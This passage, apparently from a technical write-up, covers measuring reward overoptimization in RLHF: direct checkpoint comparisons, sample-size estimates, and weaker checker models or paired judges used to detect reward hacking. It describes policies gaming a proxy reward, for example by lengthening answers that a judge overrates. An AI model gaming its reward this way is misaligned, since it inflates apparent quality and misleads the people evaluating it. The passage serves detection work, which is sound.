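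Comparing two checkpoints directly takes far fewer comparisons than testing each against the SFT policy. Suppose the 20-nat checkpoint beats the SFT policy 60% of the time and the 80-nat checkpoint beats it 55% of the time. Detecting that difference would take about 1,500 comparisons per checkpoint, or 3,000 in total. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 20-nat checkpoint would beat the 80-nat one about 55% of the time, which 800 direct comparisons are enough to detect with the same reliability.

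If people prefer the ordinary policy at 40 nats, the proxy ranked the methods wrongly. If they prefer the merged policy, the control was at fault. If the result is near 50%, any difference is probably too small to justify merging's extra training.

### Can a weaker checker correct a stronger proxy?

A team that trains on its largest reward model has only weaker reward models left as checks. These are often wrong when they disagree with the largest one about a single pair of answers, but their average scores over many answers can still reveal a fall in quality.

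If a checker's errors are independent of the proxy's, its weakness doesn't bias the result, but the test needs more answers. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation twice that of quality, so that the checker orders only 65% of random pairs correctly. If training lowers average quality by 0.2 standard deviations between two checkpoints, and the checker scores 2,000 answers from each, the expected fall in its average score is 2.8 standard errors. With a perfect checker, a fifth as many answers would give the same certainty.

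Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this. Their reward models from other pretrained copies were no larger or more accurate than the one used to choose the summaries, but their scores showed that it had overstated the gain.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with, but a constant one does no harm. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), two judges from different families graded a policy every 20 training steps, and only one of them supplied the reward. If one judge always scores half a point too high, that error can't make the gap between their scores change during training. *Rubric Dropout* therefore measured reward hacking by the change in this gap. This works only if the bias stays constant. A judge that overrates long answers will overrate the policy more and more as the policy's answers lengthen.

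A weak checker may also miss real improvements. If a policy learns to write proofs that the checker can't assess correctly, the checker's score may level off while quality keeps rising. A widening gap between the proxy's score and the checker's is therefore a reason to have people compare the checkpoints where it appears, but it doesn't by itself show that the policy is hacking the reward.
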